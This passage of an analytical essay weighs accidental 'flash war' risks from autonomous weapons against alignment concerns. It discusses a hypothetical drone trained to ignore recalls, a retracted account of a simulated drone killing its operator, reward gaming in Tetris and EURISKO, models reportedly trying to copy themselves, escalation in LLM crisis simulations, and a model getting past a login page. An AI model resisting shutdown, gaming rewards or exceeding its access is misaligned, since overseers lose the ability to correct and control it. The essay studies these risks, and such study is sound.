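Scharre concedes that history has no real examples of accidental wars. Leaders have often chosen to let an incident pass. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off. A defender of the flash war argument can answer that people made every decision in these crises, so the record is mostly evidence that human leaders are cautious. That reply is fair, but it also means the argument rests on analogy.

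Physical distance is a stronger objection. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive and that an exchange might last several hours. A ground invasion would take at least days. Leaders would have far more time than traders had in 2010.

Flight times make a whole war in seconds impossible, but they would not prevent a burst of launches that nobody could take back. Commanders usually can't recall a missile, so a system that launches automatically on warning commits its country to an attack within seconds, even if the missile lands 20 minutes later. Drones that are already close to their targets could also reach them quickly.

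Scharre expects machine-speed conflict to come first in cyberspace, where nothing physical has to move. He says Russian cyberattacks have sometimes disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. He thinks fighting too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away on land, at sea and in the air. A cyber exchange could do great damage by itself, but it would become a shooting war only if a person or another automated system used physical force.

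The research organization CNA argued in 2018 that the commonly feared dangers of AI in war pose little operational risk. Experience so far is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if opposing autonomous systems met. Scharre notes that militaries have not widely used the automatic modes of their air defenses in conflicts, and such systems have had few chances to react to similar systems on the other side. CNA's conclusion is more convincing for the weapons of 2018 than for large numbers of autonomous drones on both sides of a border.

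The war in Ukraine doesn't yet provide a test either. Both sides use huge numbers of drones, but Scharre says people control most of them remotely and the drones don't work together. Some have software that follows a target through the end of the attack after jamming cuts the radio link, but these drones are semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks without an operator, but their software was built to recognize military equipment such as vehicles.

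ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, militaries have used drones able to strike independently in a few cases in conflict zones, but not widely. None of these statements identifies an attack in Ukraine in which a drone picked out a person by itself. Even a confirmed case would show only that a machine had chosen a target, and a flash war also requires an opposing machine that responds.

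### The false report about a Chinese ship

An alarming incident in 2026 involved a chatbot. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. In September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false.

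*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's story. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Officials stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

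Accounts differ on who caught the error. In Schuler's version, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but that analyst may have been the person who used the chatbot. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that CNN's report does not make clear how the error came to light. Schuler does not say how long the correction took, but the military had time to plan a boarding and get aircraft airborne, which suggests hours rather than seconds.

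People made every decision to act, and no Chinese system was reacting to an American one, so this was not the start of a flash war. It probably helped that the operation was slow, because officials could still call off a boarding party after it had begun to prepare. The incident is better evidence of automation bias, which Army researchers had blamed for the Tornado shootdown. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

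The military is adopting AI rapidly because it wants quicker battlefield decisions and fears falling behind an opponent such as China, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, an AI command-and-control system, according to reporting cited by Keating. One was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data, and Maven's role is still in question. A race for speed can do harm long before machines act too fast for people to follow, because the people in charge have more decisions to make and less time to check each one.

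### Brakes

The simplest proposed safeguard is to keep people in control of nuclear launches. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this should be a very low bar. Britain and France have made similar statements, and he would like Russia to join them.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even a firm promise would not rule out the kind of failure behind the Chinese ship incident, because a president who ordered an attack based on a false AI-written report would not be breaking the promise.

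Checking such promises is difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos and submarines in port, but a weapon's degree of autonomy depends on its software. A country that opened its software to inspection would expose its weaknesses, and it could change the code after the inspectors left. Scharre argues that a country may keep some promises whatever others do, just as the United States gave up biological weapons partly because they could harm their user. This argument is strong for nuclear launch, which looks unwise to automate even if a rival does, but weaker for drones and missile defenses, where the slower side may expect to lose.

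Rules about behavior would be easier to check, because each side could see whether the other was complying without reading its code. In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other. In the disputed strait, the two countries could agree on how close drones may come to the coast and which radars crews may point at them. But the negotiators would have to anticipate the dangerous encounter, and a country could break the rules once it decided that war was coming.

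A broader treaty is at least two years away. In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva for the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States for weakening the text. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can also block a treaty in 2028.

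## Accident or wrong goal: how the two concerns differ

A treaty that keeps people in control of weapons works only if the weapons don't resist that control. Scharre mostly assumes they won't, because the weapons he writes about have no goals of their own. Alignment researchers don't assume this, because they worry about misalignment, meaning a system pursuing goals other than those its makers or users intended, and they think a capable enough system might resist correction.

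The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, including making as many paper clips as possible. Greater intelligence would not correct a badly chosen goal. Scharre explains in *Army of None* that the machine might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they wrote.

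Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that a system with a reasonable-looking goal will often push the quantities its designers left out of that goal to extreme values. If engineers score a drone only on the number of radars it destroys, its training won't teach it to avoid harming people near the radars or risking a war.

Resistance to correction follows from the same reasoning. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist its owner's attempts to turn it off, even if it were neither conscious nor afraid of death, because it cannot win while it is off. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources. But the argument applies only to systems that plan ahead and can take their own shutdown into account, which the Patriot's computer could not do.

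Scharre's 2016 definition of failure covers both concerns, because a system fails when it stops behaving as its operator intended, whatever the reason. But he lists the causes as malfunctions, software bugs, complex system failures, changed surroundings, hacking and human error, and does not include a wrong goal learned in training.

### A drone that ignores its recall

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar, then learns of a ceasefire and orders the drone home, but it flies on and fires. Its receiver may have broken, so that the order never arrived. Or the order may have arrived, but training had rewarded completed strikes so heavily that the software learned to carry on despite it.

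The commander sees the same attack whether the receiver or the software is at fault. If the drone normally confirms each order, silence suggests a broken receiver, while a confirmation followed by an attack suggests a software problem. But a fault between the receiver and the flight computer could also lead to an attack after a confirmation.

Engineers could find the cause by changing one condition at a time. A drone with a dead receiver responds to no orders, not even a harmless one to climb 500 feet. The badly trained drone climbs when told to, and it comes home if it has no missiles left. It ignores a recall only when obeying would prevent a strike, so it would pass a recall test over a range with no targets.

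Replacing the receiver fixes the broken drone. Engineers can also plan for the fault by programming the drone to return whenever it loses contact. Scharre told a Carnegie Council audience in 2018 that militaries will have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact, and that the choices include coming home, taking pictures and attacking planned targets. Such a rule doesn't help with the badly trained drone, because that drone is still in contact. Its makers have to change what training rewards, or add a separate circuit that disarms the missiles whatever the software does.

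Changing the rewards is hard because a penalty that keeps a drone obedient can stop working when the drone's aim improves. Suppose training gives 10 points for a completed strike and deducts 2 for ignoring a recall. If a drone hits its target one time in ten, ignoring the recall earns an average of 1 point minus the penalty, or -1, so it scores better by returning. If better software raises its hit rate to one in two, ignoring the recall earns an average of 5 points minus the penalty, or 3, so it scores better by carrying on.

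### Where the two concerns part

The two views differ most clearly on the effect of more capable software. It should prevent many of the accidents that come from brittleness, but it can make the harm from a wrong goal worse.

The causes also differ, though less sharply. In a typical accident, the weapon's instructions suit the conditions its designers expected but not the ones it encounters, whereas a weapon with a wrong goal can do harm even in the expected conditions. The Tornado shootdown falls between the two. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq, which an engineer could call either a bad specification or a failure to foresee the situation. But the Patriot's software did nothing to perpetuate the error.

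A failure can end by itself even when the system's goal is wrong. A drone with six missiles stops after six wrong shots, whether it has a bad sensor or a bad goal. The two kinds of failure differ when a system can extend its reach, as software can by copying itself to other computers. Omohundro's argument implies that a misaligned system would do this if it could, and then the supplies it started with would no longer limit the damage.

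Scharre's main remedy is a person who can halt the weapon, but he warns in *Army of None* that a malfunctioning swarm might be unable to accept a shutdown command, and that a software "kill switch" can have bugs like any other software. He therefore values physical controls, such as the circuit breaker on the Navy's Aegis air defense system. Physical controls also help against a misaligned weapon, as long as people can reach them and the weapon cannot stop them.

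Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want, so that they have a reason to accept an order to stop. He and three Berkeley colleagues worked this out mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). For example, a drone might estimate an 80% chance that a target is an enemy radar, which would make a strike worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that it is friendly, which would make a strike worth −20. Attacking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points on average. Letting a commander who knows the truth decide is worth 8, because the commander would allow the strike only if the target were an enemy radar. The advantage disappears if the drone is certain about the target, and it shrinks if the commander often decides wrongly. Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute and poor information, so deferring to them would have brought less benefit.

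### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a real case of a weapon resisting correction. He told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that hunted air defenses. The drone earned points for killing threats, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack. "It killed the operator," he said, according to DroneXL (2023). He went on to say, according to Aviacionline, that the drone then destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

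News outlets picked up the story from the society's summary of the conference, according to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. Hamilton then told the society that he "misspoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the society's correction, in which he says, "We've never run that experiment". He added that the Air Force did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

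The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, but it does illustrate how penalizing one bad method can leave another open. Destroying the tower helps only if the drone is allowed to fire when it receives no instruction, a design choice that retellings tend to overlook. If the drone needed approval before each shot, cutting off the operator would earn it no points, although it might still gain by misleading the operator.

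Games provide real examples of the underlying problem. *Army of None* describes a program from 2013 that learned to pause Tetris just before losing, so that it never lost. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO developed rules of thumb for a game and ranked them by how much they helped it win. One rule earned the highest possible score by listing itself as the originator of other successful rules. Both programs satisfied their scoring systems in ways their programmers had not intended, but neither could resist a person who wanted to switch it off.

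### Scharre on advanced AI

Scharre writes in a footnote to his 2016 report that a future general AI might adapt to novel situations, which would address brittleness. He adds that such systems would bring "other potentially more serious challenges" and refers readers to Bostrom.

In a chapter of *Army of None*, Scharre doubts that AI will develop through an "intelligence explosion", in which machines quickly design ever smarter machines. He expects systems that far exceed people at particular tasks and remain brittle elsewhere. But he argues that even a narrow system could be dangerous if it can do harm, has goals that people did not intend and does not respond to correction. He is certain that misaligned goals will appear in future systems.

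He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020) that the stakes of autonomous weapons are "certainly not existential", unless someone connects them to nuclear launch decisions. He was more concerned about advanced malware. Software that copies itself, gathers resources and adapts might have a misaligned goal, or it might have no goal beyond replication, like a virus. Such software could be as hard to stop as a misaligned system, even though no one could say what it was trying to achieve.

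By October 2025, when he recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre thought it "kind of bonkers" to deny that AI with human-level general abilities could transform society within a few decades. He said "the scary stuff" was things like biological weapons designed with AI's help, not autonomous weapons. He also said language models had occasionally tried to copy themselves to preserve their goals, but were not yet good enough at software engineering to do it well. Models have since become much better at software engineering.

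Scharre said that security officials will study a hypothetical war with China in great detail but dismiss an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and takes down a power grid as something from the movies. People reacted the same way to drone swarms 15 years earlier. He partly blames writers who jump from human-level AI to unlimited power without explaining how a program would overcome physical limits. One exception to this dismissiveness is *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press in which Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade.

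### Incentives and negligence

Some dangers don't fit well into either category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts had concentrated on misuse and accidents and neglected how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their examples include its possible effects on nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. An analyst taking this perspective, which they call "structural", would ask, for instance, whether a technology makes people trade safety for performance or makes a competition look more like winner-take-all.

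In the imagined clash in the disputed strait, the drone failed in Scharre's sense, because no leader wanted it to fire. But the clash is partly structural, since even perfectly obedient weapons would not remove each government's fear of being slower than the other.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objects to the word "accident" because it suggests bad luck, when a catastrophe could come from negligence without any intent to harm. The Tornado shootdown supports him, because testing had already shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for missiles. One reply is that the word does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That is a fair point, but negligence calls for a different remedy than bad luck does. When an organization knows about a fault and leaves it in place, more testing will not help unless somebody has the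 authority to keep the weapon out of service.

### Do capable models fail at random?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI models fail consistently, as a system with a wrong goal would, or unpredictably. They generally asked a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, which stays the same across attempts (such as choosing the same wrong answer every time), and variance, which changes. Error equals bias squared plus variance. The share that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence", which is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if none are.

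The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

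Averaging several answers reduced the variance, and doubling the number of answers roughly halved it. But a weapon cannot average the results of several missile launches.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This supports Scharre's emphasis on accidents, but they note a large exception. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they saw no meaningful flaw in what training had rewarded. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is wrong, which is the case Bostrom and Russell have in mind.

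Consistent failure is also an unreliable sign of a wrong goal. The drone with the dead receiver ignores every recall, so its error is all bias, although it is not pursuing any goal. If a loose connection loses one order in five at random, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 80%. Suppose a badly trained drone always ignores the order when a target is in sight, which is one of five equally common situations. Its error-incoherence is 0 if testers examine each situation separately and 80% if they pool all five. The measure can therefore miss a wrong goal if testers do not know which situations to separate. It would also count Scharre's worst accident, a fleet that shares one flaw, as a consistent failure.

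### Models that escalate without malfunctioning

Escalation in crisis simulations is hard to classify as an accident or a wrong goal, because a language model can escalate a conflict without malfunctioning. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues tested five models of the time in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, copies of one model led eight imaginary countries and chose among actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

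Those models are long out of date, but the worry remains with newer ones. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

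An accident analyst could say the models faced conditions their makers had not prepared them for. An alignment researcher could say training had given them the wrong priorities. A third possibility is that the models were competing because the simulation had cast them as leaders in a contest. Researchers could test this by telling the models that any nuclear use counts as defeat. If the models still escalated, the case for wrong priorities would be stronger. In a real crisis, the outcome would also depend heavily on how officials treated the models' advice, as with the false report about the Chinese ship.

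The same difficulty could arise outside simulations. Suppose a company gives a model an office task on the internet, and the model gets around a login page it was supposed to leave alone. This would look more like the badly trained drone than the broken one, because the model would be competent and the login page would be blocking its task. But one such case would not show that the model had a lasting goal of escaping control, and the company might just have given it more access than was safe. Cutting off its internet access would limit the harm under either explanation but would not change the model's behavior.
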